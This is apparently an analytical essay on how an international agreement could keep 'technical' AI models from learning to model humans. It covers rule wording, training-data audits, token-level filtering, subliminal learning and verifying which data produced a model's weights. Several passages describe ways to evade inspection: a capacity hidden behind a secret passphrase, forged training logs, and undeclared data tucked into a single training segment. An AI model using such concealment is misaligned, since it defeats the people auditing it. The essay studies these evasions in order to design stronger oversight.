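Kumar and Garrabrant call what a system can learn about people from seemingly unrelated tasks "implicit human models". *Thoughts on Human Models* gives the example of designing a transit system, since it is hard to specify a system for human use without including some information about humans. Abstract puzzles are a subtler example because they contain information about their designers, especially if the designers tuned them toward more human-centered problems.

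A system can learn to model humans even from school physics problems. The answers are usually tidy numbers, nearly every quantity in the question is needed, and the hardest problem tends to come last. These patterns come from the person who sets the exam, not from physics. A system that learns them can guess better, and it has then learned a small model of that person.

Computer code reveals more about people. Programmers add an "Are you sure?" prompt before a file is deleted because they expect users to click the wrong button, and they write password rules because they expect people to choose bad passwords. They also leave comments to warn the next programmer about a mistake the last one made. Bug fixes partly record what programmers wrongly believed about their own code, so tracking false beliefs may help a model learn to predict bug fixes.

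Researchers writing a paper try to anticipate what their readers know and will object to. For example, a mathematician leaves out steps that colleagues can fill in, and a biologist reports an extra control experiment because a referee is likely to ask for it. A model trained to continue such papers could learn what persuades an expert reviewer, which is the knowledge that would most weaken a human audit of its work.

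Engineering specifications mostly contain facts and regularities, such as the height of a stair or the force needed to open a fire door. Some also reflect expectations about what people will do. A factory press may work only when the operator has both hands on the controls, because its designers expected that someone would eventually reach inside. Train drivers have to keep pressing a pedal because railway companies expect some of them to fall asleep or collapse.

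Karvonen's model shows that a network can learn something about people from a very sparse record. But a network won't necessarily learn everything it could from these materials. It needs enough examples, and the information has to lower the loss enough to be worth representing. A model trained on a million stair specifications may learn a lot about human legs and nothing about persuasion.

### Three ways to word the rule

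The strictest wording would require that the weights contain no trace of any model of humans. Hardly any useful technical model would satisfy it, and inspectors couldn't test it because it isn't clear what counts as a trace. Karvonen's probe was right 69.3% of the time on a network that had never been trained, so inspectors would have to decide how far above such a baseline a score must be to count as a trace, which turns the rule into a threshold. In practice, the rule would pass any model in which inspectors failed to detect a trace, and it would let them fail any developer they disliked.

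A second wording would require the model to score below an agreed limit on agreed tests of human modeling. This rule is the easiest to check, because the inspector only has to run the tests and compare the scores, but the limit needs a sensible baseline. If governments tested how well models predict human chess moves and set the limit at 40% accuracy, Leela would fail even though it never learned from a human game. With a limit of 50%, Leela would pass and each Maia network would fail when tested near its own rating band, but the weakest Maia result, 46%, would pass.

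A performance limit also misses any capacity that the tests don't elicit. Karvonen's chess model would score below the limit on a written test of theory of mind because it can't read the questions.

The third wording sets a minimum relearning cost, so that it also covers knowledge that a little fine-tuning would bring out. It requires a reference model, trained in the same way as the technical model but without the restriction, to show what the missing capacity would look like. The relearning cost is then the smallest amount of fine-tuning data that brings the technical model up to the reference model's score:

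C(W) = min { |D| : S(W after fine-tuning on D) ≥ S(R) }

W stands for the weights under inspection, D for a set of fine-tuning data, |D| for its size in tokens, R for the reference model and S for the score on an agreed test. The developer complies if the relearning cost, C(W), is at least a threshold T. A model that matches the reference model without fine-tuning has a relearning cost of zero.

Suppose, with invented figures, that T is 100 million tokens and the reference model scores 85% on new false-belief stories. If an inspector trains the technical model to 85% with 2 million tokens, that proves a breach. Reaching only 60% with 100 million tokens doesn't prove compliance, because better data or a better training method might have succeeded. The formula takes the minimum over every possible dataset, and nobody can try them all. A workable agreement would have to specify the training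 methods, data and effort that inspectors must use, and certify only that the model stayed below the reference score in those tests.

T also needs a baseline. The natural one is the amount of training needed to teach the same skill to a comparable network known to have started without it. If that network needs 400 million tokens and the developer's needs 2 million, the developer's weights gave it a very large head start. That head start might not come from prior knowledge of psychology, since a model that is good at learning in general could pick the subject up quickly. As technical models improve, honest developers may therefore find it harder to stay above a fixed threshold.

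A relearning rule would allow a model whose owner has the resources to exceed the threshold, as a government might. It would also allow a model with limited abilities to model humans. A model that scored 80% against the reference model's 85% might be quite capable of misleading people, but it would comply if gaining the last five points took more resources than the threshold. Governments could prevent this by also requiring the technical model to score well below the reference model before fine-tuning.

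Both rules also depend on the choice of test. A test of factual knowledge would fail a model for knowing how tall people are, while a test of only false-belief stories would miss a model that had learned to estimate its user's expertise. An agreement would need separate tests and limits for each kind of human model it restricts. It would also need to specify what users may put in a prompt. A capable model might learn a lot about people from a psychology textbook pasted into its prompt, with no change to its weights, and the relearning cost would not reflect this unless the inspectors counted those tokens too.

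## Auditing the training data

An inspector can read a model's training data to check whether the model could have learned about people. Questioning the finished model may miss a capacity that the developer trained it to reveal only after a secret passphrase. The model still has to learn that capacity from some data, though, and the inspector can read the data without knowing the passphrase.

### The steps of an audit

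The inspector first needs the whole corpus, including the pretraining text, every dataset used for fine-tuning, and any grades that people or other models gave during training, because grades carry information about the graders. A sample picked by the developer is not enough, because the developer could leave out the worst material. The inspector also needs separate evidence that the developer trained the model on this corpus rather than another.

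A trillion tokens of training data is roughly 750 billion words, which would take one person about 5,700 years to read at 250 words a minute without sleep. Software therefore has to do most of the auditing, and it needs a definition of forbidden content precise enough to apply to a single passage.

An inspector could base a labeling guide on research on theory of mind. *ZenGen* (2026), which describes a way of training language models in social reasoning, sorts its training examples into belief, desire, intention, perspective, empathy, communication and knowledge. A guide based on these categories would need many rulings on borderline cases. For example, a bug report in which a programmer writes that she thought a function returned meters is ordinary engineering text, but it also describes a false belief.

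The simplest labeling tool is a list of keywords such as "believes", "jealous" and "persuade". It takes little compute, and both sides can run it and get the same result. But it would flag a manual that mentions what input a program "expects", and it would miss "She looked in the drawer where she had left it", which contains no psychological terms but may be a complete false-belief story. A classifier, which is a smaller model trained on labeled examples, can take context into account. It gives each passage a score, and the filter removes everything above a chosen threshold. The filter's recall is the share of the forbidden content that it removes, and its precision is the share of the removed content that was forbidden.

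A developer's own keyword check can be misleading. Liu (2026) found this in *Lüshi-1840*, on the easier problem of training a classical Chinese model only on books composed before 1840. The first attempt dated many books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines, and so assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. Liu then used a language model to date the books again and wrote rules to delete paragraphs with late markers, such as the names of later reigns. A search for the same markers found almost nothing, but this confirmed only that the rules had run. When Liu searched for markers that the rules did not use, he or she found at least four whole books that appear to be later than 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of the tests on the finished model exposed this material. An inspector should therefore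 search with terms and classifiers that the developer has never seen.

People still have to read some of the text. Liu inspected 150 books that had passed the dating step, 90 of them from the parts of the collection where errors were most likely, and found one probable error and one doubtful case. Picking risky books is a good way to find faults in a filter, but estimating how common the faults are requires a random sample.

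### What a good filter leaves behind

Suppose, with invented figures, that a corpus contains a trillion tokens, that 2% of them concern people, and that a filter has 99% recall. The number of such tokens left is

10^12 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.99) = 200 million

That is around 150 million words, or 1,500 long novels.

A random sample could easily miss all the remaining text about people. If the filter removed only text about people, about 980 billion tokens remain, and roughly one in 4,900 concerns people. If that text comes in passages of 100 tokens, an inspector who reads 1,000 random passages has about an 82% chance of finding none of it. When someone reads n random passages and finds nothing, the usual 95% upper limit on the true share is about 3/n. After 15,000 clean passages, which is more than a million words, the limit is 0.02%, or 196 million tokens of this corpus. To lower the limit to a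 million tokens, inspectors would have to read almost three million passages and find nothing.

They can save effort by concentrating on passages that scored just below the filter's threshold. They can also run two different detectors over the remaining text and compare the results, as biologists do when they estimate a fish population by catching, marking and catching again:

total ≈ (found by detector A × found by detector B) / found by both

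If a keyword list finds 60,000 passages and a classifier finds 50,000, with 30,000 in common, the estimated total is 100,000. Together they find 80,000, so about 20,000 remain undetected. This estimate assumes that the two detectors miss passages independently, which is doubtful here. Both would probably miss a set of physics problems whose order reveals the examiner's habits, so the true number of undetected passages would be higher.

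How much the leftovers matter depends on how little text a model needs in order to learn something from it.

### Removing medicine from a model

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) measured this for medicine. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They wanted a model that knew as little medicine as possible but was still good at neighboring subjects such as biology.

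Rathi and Radford compared two kinds of filter. A document filter drops a whole web page if a classifier labels it medical. A token filter classifies each token in context, since "virus" may refer to an infection or a computer program, and leaves the non-medical tokens in place. They tested two versions of the token filter. With loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder also replaces those tokens in the input.

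Labeling single tokens by hand would have taken too long, so Rathi and Radford used an existing model, Gemma 2 9B, and found 600 internal features that respond to medical content. They labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated at least one, to cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They used these labels to train a much smaller classifier, with 224 million weights. On web text it reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.894. If precision and recall were equal, a filter this accurate would miss about 2.1 billion tokens in the invented example above, ten times as many as one with 99% recall.

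Rathi and Radford then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and measured their loss on medical papers. They expressed the damage as a slowdown:

slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering were more effective on larger models.

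Loss is an imperfect measure of ability, particularly when the filter acts directly on the loss, so Rathi and Radford also tested the largest models on medical exam questions. The filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and on questions in the style of the United States licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and had no noticeable effect in other subjects. The filtered models also did badly on common health questions that required free-form answers. One wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Token filtering made the answers ten times less correct according to the paper's text, and up to twenty times less correct according to the chart's caption.

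The missing knowledge was also harder to restore than knowledge suppressed after training. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until the models matched the unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as one treated with a leading method of "unlearning", which tries to erase a subject from a finished model. The ratio for document filtering was 1.5, though *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) had reported a tenfold advantage for it. For every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining.

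When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective, and the damage kept growing until errors were common. A developer with a poor classifier can partly compensate by lowering the threshold, so that the filter removes nearly all the forbidden text but also a lot of harmless text. In tests on models of up to 521 million weights, losing harmless text did little harm to the larger models, but the most aggressive filters lowered performance in every subject. An inspector should therefore ask which classifier and threshold the developer used.

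These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to keep a model ignorant by filtering its training data, but the models were small. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently large model might learn a capability from the few examples the filter misses. They give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its training documents were in English, but some quoted a phrase or sentence of French, and researchers could elicit basic French from the model. A document filter that kept only English pages would have let those fragments through.

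### A model that was supposed to stop at 1930

The model talkie is an example of a sincere attempt to keep a whole category of information out of a large model. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes how its developers trained it, with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. Talkie is not a technical model, since its training data included books and newspapers full of people, and its developers fine-tuned it partly on etiquette manuals. But they were trying to keep out information about later events, and a date is much easier to define than content about people.

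Later knowledge got in anyway. Levine and colleagues explain that a modern document may carry a wrong date, and an old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes. They filtered the corpus document by document, using a classifier that looked for anachronistic word sequences. An earlier version with 7 billion weights still "clearly knew" about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws. Some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany also leaked into the 13-billion-weight version. Levine and colleagues are now working on better ways to detect leaks.

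They also measured how well the model predicted short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. Its predictions got worse for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s. Such an average shows that the model had learned much less about later decades, but it can't show whether a particular fact leaked into the training data.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested talkie from the outside by asking it about 1,025 events from after its cutoff. It scored 0.0% under a strict standard, which required the right year and correct details beyond the question, and 0.9% under a looser one that ignored the year. But the same version of talkie met the strict standard on only 34.5% of the events from before its cutoff, which it had every chance to read about, so a wrong answer was weak evidence that the information was missing from its training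 data.

Luo and colleagues had leaks in their own model too, which was supposed to stop at 1913. They traced two of them, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library catalogs. A catalog may list a journal under the year it began, so a journal founded before 1913 could bring in volumes printed decades later. With access to the data, an inspector can search for the source of a suspicious answer and then look for other documents that got through in the same way.

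The talkie project was also exposed to modern influence that an audit of the old books would not have covered. After pretraining, Levine and colleagues used one Claude model to grade talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that such feedback inevitably shapes talkie's behavior in anachronistic ways, and report that the 7-billion-parameter version came out of this stage "speaking in listicles". They also found that modern software for transcribing scanned pages tends to insert modern facts into the text. A developer who used a general chatbot to clean a technical model's data or grade its answers would run similar risks.

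Researchers can study such gaps by comparing talkie with its modern twin, a reference model with the same design and the same amount of training compute. The *talkie 13b* release page from talkie-lm provides both models.

### Facts that no document contains

Even if a filter removed every statement of a fact, the remaining documents might together imply it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model can make such inferences during training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places identified only by labels such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, and none of the roughly 5,000 examples for each place named it. Afterwards the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about which country it was in and what people ate there. Its accuracy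 was far from perfect but consistently higher than the baseline.

Other models in the study learned how biased a coin was from individual flips, or could define a function after seeing only its inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 wherever the researchers compared them. The ability was unreliable, though, and the model failed completely on some functions.

Later researchers found that narrow training data could have broader effects. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts an experiment in which models trained to make risky choices could then describe themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes another in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to behave in general as though it lived in that century. A search of the training data for content about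 people would not flag those bird names.

It isn't clear how much of a risk this is for a technical model. GPT-3.5 already had information about where Paris was and what Parisians eat, so fine-tuning only had to attach a new label to an existing concept. A model trained from the start on filtered data would have fewer concepts about people to label. But Karvonen's model learned to estimate players' skill from scratch, using evidence scattered across chess moves. Whether a model could also learn to represent other people's beliefs from such evidence is an open question, and an inspector who reads documents one at a time can't easily answer it.

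### Traits carried by unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which one language model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. In a typical experiment, the researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and have it write sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains something else, then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the numbers. When asked for its favorite animal, the student names the owl more often than it did before fine-tuning.

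van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to politicians and to chess moves. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, number sequences from a teacher primed to favor Donald Trump raised the share of answers that named him from about 0.06% to about 78%. Chess moves also carried preferences, though more weakly. But the effect varied a great deal. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that loved elephants became less likely to name elephants, and a third model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect at all.

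Reading the data would not have helped much. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the numbers written by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones, it scored 0.53, where 0.50 is chance. The numbers may still carry a statistical trace of the preference. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often each number appeared. These substitutes still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in small Pythia models, but 5% to 36% in OLMo models. An inspector could look for unusual frequencies, but would need clean output from the same model for comparison.

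Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. Cloud and colleagues' theory and experiments suggested that teacher and student had to start from the same weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect is even more fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. In their experiments, the effect was strongest when this addition was medium-sized and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. In one setup, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test began with the same standing instruction as the training, but in only 12.9% without it. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

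Tang and colleagues found counterexamples to both conditions. They produced the effect in a Pythia model while fine-tuning all its weights. They also found it, though much weaker, between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or design. Among students that outdid every comparison model, the median rise in the preference was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, and 0.8 points when their starting weights and the order of their training data both differed. An inspector therefore can't rule out the effect just because the teacher was a different model, but has more reason to worry if it was the same one.

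Tang and colleagues also studied training in which the teacher writes no text. The student continues ordinary documents itself and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The teacher's preference passed to the student this way too, and more consistently. When the researchers excluded animal names from the calculation, the effect shrank sharply but did not disappear between copies of the same model. The documents are only part of what the student learns from here, so an audit would have to cover the teacher as well.

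*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student model can pick up a trait related to its teacher's instead of the same one, so testing the student only for the teacher's trait may miss the transfer. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), existing methods of preventing transfer require knowing the trait beforehand.

For an agreement on technical models, the danger is probably smaller than these results suggest. The replications tested preferences, such as a fondness for owls, which are very different from the ability to track what someone believes. A more plausible risk is that a developer has a general chatbot write a million physics problems, and the technical model trained on them picks up some of the chatbot's habits toward its users, such as telling them what they want to hear. An agreement could address this by forbidding training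 on the output of any model that would itself fail inspection, and by requiring developers to record the source of all machine-generated text.

### Knowledge and skills

The filtering experiments removed bodies of knowledge, such as medicine. Their success with medicine doesn't show that filtering would work for theory of mind, which is a skill.

If a medical exam asks which drug treats a certain infection, a model that has never read the answer has little chance of working it out. But the story of Sally and her sandwich requires no facts from psychology, so a model might solve it with general abilities it learned elsewhere, such as from debugging servers with outdated records.

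Rathi and Radford recognize that their classifier looks for tokens related to medicine, while an ideal filter would remove the tokens that make a model better at medicine, whatever they are about. The two sets evidently overlapped enough for the filter to work. The overlap could be much smaller for theory of mind, because the most useful training examples may be bug fixes and proofs written for a skeptical reader, which a filter for content about people would not remove.

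A general ability can survive the removal of a subject from the training data. The language model talkie was trained on text that predates digital computers, yet it could occasionally write a new program when Levine and colleagues put some short ones in the prompt. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. All of its correct programs were about this simple, so removing the subject still eliminated nearly all of the skill.

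One finding gives some hope that filtering could work for theory of mind as well. *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) describes a program that generates difficult stories about what characters know and believe. The paper reports that language models struggled even to track the state of the world, which it regards as a foundation for tracking mental states. Fine-tuning on stories that required theory of mind improved a model's theory of mind, but stories that required only state tracking were not enough. If the same is true of pretraining, a corpus full of server logs might teach a model to track records without teaching it to track beliefs. This evidence is indirect, however, because the models in these experiments had already been trained on a great deal of text about people.

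It is also not known which texts teach models theory of mind. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) conjectured that models might learn it more efficiently from text that spells out what characters think and intend, or from dialogue. Removing such text from pretraining and then measuring theory of mind would test this. A brief literature search found no experiment that did this with social or mental-state text, though one may exist.

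The closest match, *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023), suggests filtering out text about conscious states so that a model's statements about its own experience would not simply repeat what people have written. It recommends training a classifier on human labels and removing too much text rather than too little. It acknowledges that the filtered model might still describe consciousness indirectly and would be less commercially valuable. To limit the commercial loss, a developer could train on the filtered data first, save a copy of the weights, and then train on the rest. Under an agreement on technical models, however, the saved copy might pass an inspection while the developer used the later one.

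Rathi and Radford's method could be adapted to the missing experiment. Researchers would train pairs of models of increasing size, one on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus without text about mental states, and compare their scores on new false-belief problems. They would have to write some of the problems in plain technical language, about robots or servers with outdated information, so that a filtered model would not fail only because it didn't know the words. Until someone does this, no one can tell whether removing 99% of the text about people would set back a model's theory of mind by a factor of thousands or hardly at all.

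## Proving which data produced the weights

The findings of a data audit apply to a model only if that data alone produced it. A developer could give inspectors a clean corpus of physics papers together with weights trained on something else. The inspectors would find no problems in the papers, but they wouldn't learn anything about the weights.

Provenance attestation is evidence that the declared data produced the weights. The most direct check would be to repeat the entire training run on that data and compare the two sets of weights. But Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government doing this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Small numerical differences between the two runs would also build up, so even an honest developer's weights wouldn't match exactly. Researchers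 have instead designed protocols in which the inspector repeats only short stretches of the run.

### Rerunning parts of a training run

Before training begins, the developer gives the inspector cryptographic hashes of the training data, the code and the starting weights. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, often 256 bits long. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The hashes don't reveal what is in the files, but they let the inspector catch a developer who later presents different training data.

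During training, the developer logs which documents went into each step and regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. The stretch of training between two checkpoints is a segment. For a model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each, 1,000 checkpoints take up about a petabyte, and the other numbers the training program needs to resume take up more.

After training, the developer gives the inspector hashes of all the checkpoints. The inspector picks segments at random only after receiving the hashes. For each segment, the developer supplies the starting checkpoint, the documents and the settings. The inspector checks these against the hashes, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

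The two results will differ slightly even if the developer is honest. Computers round their numbers, so the order of additions matters. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). AI chips add in whatever order is fastest, which can vary from one run to the next. The inspector therefore has to accept a small error, which Choi and colleagues measure as

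error = distance between the rerun and reported weights / average distance the two moved during the segment

If both sets of weights moved 10 units and ended 0.05 units apart, the error is 0.5%. An inspector will accuse honest developers if the tolerance for this error is too low, and may miss undeclared data if it is too high.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of record so that the owner of a stolen model could prove who had trained it, and so that companies that outsource training could check the work. The scheme was meant to make faking a record take at least as much computation as real training. That is enough to deter a thief who steals a model to save money, but it may not deter a government that has already trained a forbidden model and is willing to spend as much again to hide it. Researchers later found that the original scheme was vulnerable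 even to attacks that take less computation than training.

Choi and colleagues set a stricter standard, proof-of-training-data, under which a false record should fail however much the developer is willing to spend, as long as the computation is feasible. Training normally starts from random weights and takes the documents in random order, and a developer who can choose both can more easily construct a false record. The main change in their protocol is that both depend on a seed computed from the hashes of all the training documents. Changing one character in one document completely changes the starting weights and the document order. This makes it very hard to train a model first and find a cleaner dataset to match it afterwards, because every candidate dataset would require a different run.

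Choi and colleagues also found a test that takes little compute and that an inspector can apply to every segment. A language model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. If the developer's log is accurate, the model's predictions of the documents listed for each segment should improve sharply at the next checkpoint. Choi and colleagues estimate that running their new tests on a 1% sample of the documents takes 1.3% as much compute as the training run.

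This test can show that the developer used the declared data, but it can't show that the developer used nothing else, because the inspector has no copy of the undeclared documents to test. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this with a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, trained in 18 segments. In one segment they secretly added either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% of computer code. The memorization test didn't detect the addition, but the weights had changed by a suspiciously large amount during that segment, and rerunning it revealed the added data. They acknowledge that an inspector would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, and they describe their methods as heuristics, with no proof that a clever developer couldn't evade them.

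### How many segments an inspector has to rerun

Suppose that a fraction p of the segments is irregular and that rerunning an irregular segment always exposes it. If the inspector draws n segments at random, and may draw the same one twice, then

chance of finding at least one irregular segment = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the segments are irregular, about 298 draws give a 95% chance of finding one. In a run of 1,000 segments, those draws would cover about 258 different segments, so the inspector would repeat roughly a quarter of the training.

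If only one of the run's 1,000 segments is irregular, the chance of finding it equals the share of segments that the inspector reruns. Rerunning the same 258 segments gives a chance of about 26%, and a 95% chance would require rerunning 950.

Shorter segments reduce the computation the inspector needs but don't solve this problem. A developer who saves 100,000 checkpoints instead of 1,000 needs about 100 petabytes of storage for the model above. The inspector can rerun 298 segments with about 0.3% of the training compute and have a 95% chance of catching a developer who cheated in 1% of all segments. But if all the undeclared data fits into one segment, the inspector's chance of checking that segment is also about 0.3%.

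Random sampling therefore works well against violations that require a lot of data. In a run of a trillion tokens, 1% is 10 billion tokens, enough to fill a library with novels. But a model may need far less to learn something about people, just as GPT-2 picked up basic French from scattered quotations. If 2 million tokens were enough to give the model the missing capacity, they would make up 0.2% of a single billion-token segment. An inspector would probably not draw that segment, and the change in the weights might be too small to distinguish from hardware noise.

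Inspectors can improve their chances of catching a violation by rerunning some training segments that look suspicious. Jia and colleagues rerun the segments where the weights changed most, since ordinary training tends to take small steps. Text about people might produce an unusually large change in a model that has otherwise seen only engineering text, although nobody seems to have tested this. A developer who knows how inspectors choose segments has a reason to keep any violation inconspicuous, so inspectors should still choose some at random.

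### Whether weights identify their data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that it is impossible in principle to work out from a model's finished weights which data produced them. They were studying the unlearning that privacy laws may require, where a company removes the influence of one person's data from a model. If they are right, inspectors would need records kept during training, even though keeping them is inconvenient.

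The argument depends on how training averages over documents. At each step, the training algorithm takes a small batch of documents, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. In a network with a single weight, one batch might contain an engineering report that would raise the weight by 3 and a love letter that would lower it by 1, for an average change of +1. Another batch might contain two engineering reports, one that would raise the weight by 2 and one that would leave it alone. The average change is again +1, so the weight ends up with the same value, and no one can tell from that value whether the batch included the love letter.

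In a real network, the two averages have to agree for every weight at once. Thudi and colleagues found substitute batches whose averages closely matched the originals on standard models and datasets. A developer could replace every batch that contained a particular document and so produce a log that leads to practically the same weights but omits the document. They concluded that a company can prove only that it followed a particular procedure, and only if the procedure allows outside scrutiny.

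Later researchers accepted that such forgery was possible but disputed how useful it would be to a cheat. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much honest reruns differ because of hardware and software. They tested several kinds of network, including transformers, the design behind most language models. The errors left by existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger than these differences, so an inspector who set the tolerance close to the honest variation would reject those forgeries.

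Suliman and colleagues also describe a stricter position, taken earlier by Baluta and others, that the inspector can refuse any error because a rerun on the original hardware and software should reproduce the weights exactly. Existing forgeries can't meet that standard. Suliman and colleagues consider it unrealistic to demand an exact match every time, because the original equipment may not be available. They suspect that finding a perfect forgery made of valid data is computationally infeasible even for simple models, but they have not proved it. Baluta's *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* also presents a test of whether a particular training step is unforgeable, meaning that no two training samples would produce the same update at that point.

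Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare forgeries are. They treat each item of data as a point in a space with d dimensions and ask what share of the space would imitate a given update to within an error of ε. Under their assumptions, this share shrinks roughly in proportion to

ε^((d − r)/2)

where r counts the directions in which the data can change with little effect on the update. If ε is 0.01 and d − r is 20, the expression equals 10^−20, and real data has far more dimensions than that.

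The rarity of forgeries offers limited reassurance, because a dishonest developer would search for one rather than find it by chance. Dixit and colleagues reply that the forged data would have to be very unusual, so an inspector could detect it with statistical tests. Their calculation also assumes that data can vary continuously, but text consists of discrete tokens.

Forgery is probably harder for a technical model than in Thudi and colleagues' experiments. Their theoretical result assumes that the original and substitute data come from the same distribution, but a developer who had trained on novels would have to find turbine manuals that changed the weights in the same way. If the random seed also depends on the data, as Choi and colleagues propose, replacing even one document changes the entire run.

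A developer who kept no record during training can't prove later which data it used by handing over the weights, because more than one training history could have produced them. Governments that agreed to this kind of inspection would have to exclude existing models or accept weaker evidence for them.

### What membership inference can add

One kind of weaker evidence comes from membership inference, which tests whether a particular document was in a model's training data. The usual sign is that the model predicts the document better than it predicts similar documents it has never seen. Choi and colleagues use this measure in their memorization test:

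memorization = average loss on unseen documents − loss on the document in question

Suppose a model presented as technical has an average loss of 3.2 per token on newly written personal letters, but 1.1 on a letter from a published collection. The difference suggests that the model saw that letter in training. If dozens of letters from the collection showed a similar difference, the developer would need to explain why.

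A large difference is not proof by itself, because the published letter may be full of stock phrases or a textbook on the declared list may quote it. An inspector can reduce such errors by comparing the results with those of a reference model that definitely was not trained on the collection.

Membership inference is much less useful for showing that data was absent from training. The inspector can test only the documents they have, and the developer may have used private messages or text that a chatbot wrote for the purpose. The effect that Choi and colleagues measured also weakens as training continues, so a model may have learned from a document and since lost the traces. And a model can learn how people deceive each other from a thousand stories without memorizing the wording of any of them.

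An accused developer might respond with a training log that leaves out the document. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) examines this defense, which works only if the developer can forge a log that passes inspection. Membership inference is therefore most useful together with an attested record of the data the developer claims to have used. Inspectors can then use membership inference to check specific suspicions about what is missing from the record.

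### Mathematical proofs of training

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for sampling. They let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training for models built from decision trees. Under this definition, an honest developer can always produce a valid proof, and a developer who produces one must have a dataset from which the declared training method yields the declared model. The inspector learns nothing about the data or the model beyond the commitments, which, like hashes, fix the data and model without revealing them.

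Such a proof covers every training step, so it can't miss an irregular segment as sampling can. It requires a huge amount of computation, because the developer has to turn each step, including the backward pass that calculates how to adjust the weights, into a system of equations and prove that the equations hold. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) judged the technique feasible for "useful, albeit limited, models", and noted that most early work covered simple methods such as logistic regression. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Kaizen, a system that makes it easier to combine the proofs of many training steps.

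Even Kaizen is far too slow for a large language model. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network that is tiny by current standards. Choi and colleagues trained their small GPT-2 for 18,000 steps. At 15 minutes each, proving those steps would take about half a year, and each step of training a language model would probably take longer to prove.

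Proofs of fine-tuning are closer to practical use. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) limits the developer to a method that trains a small addition to the weights, so the proofs need much less computation. In one test, a step on 2,048 tokens took about 17 seconds to prove with a smaller addition and 31 seconds with a larger one. At 17 seconds per step, one machine would take a little over two hours to prove training on a million tokens and about 260 years for a trillion. A laptop could check the final proof in less than a fifth of a second. Under an agreement, a developer might therefore prove the whole fine-tuning stage and rely on sampling for pretraining.

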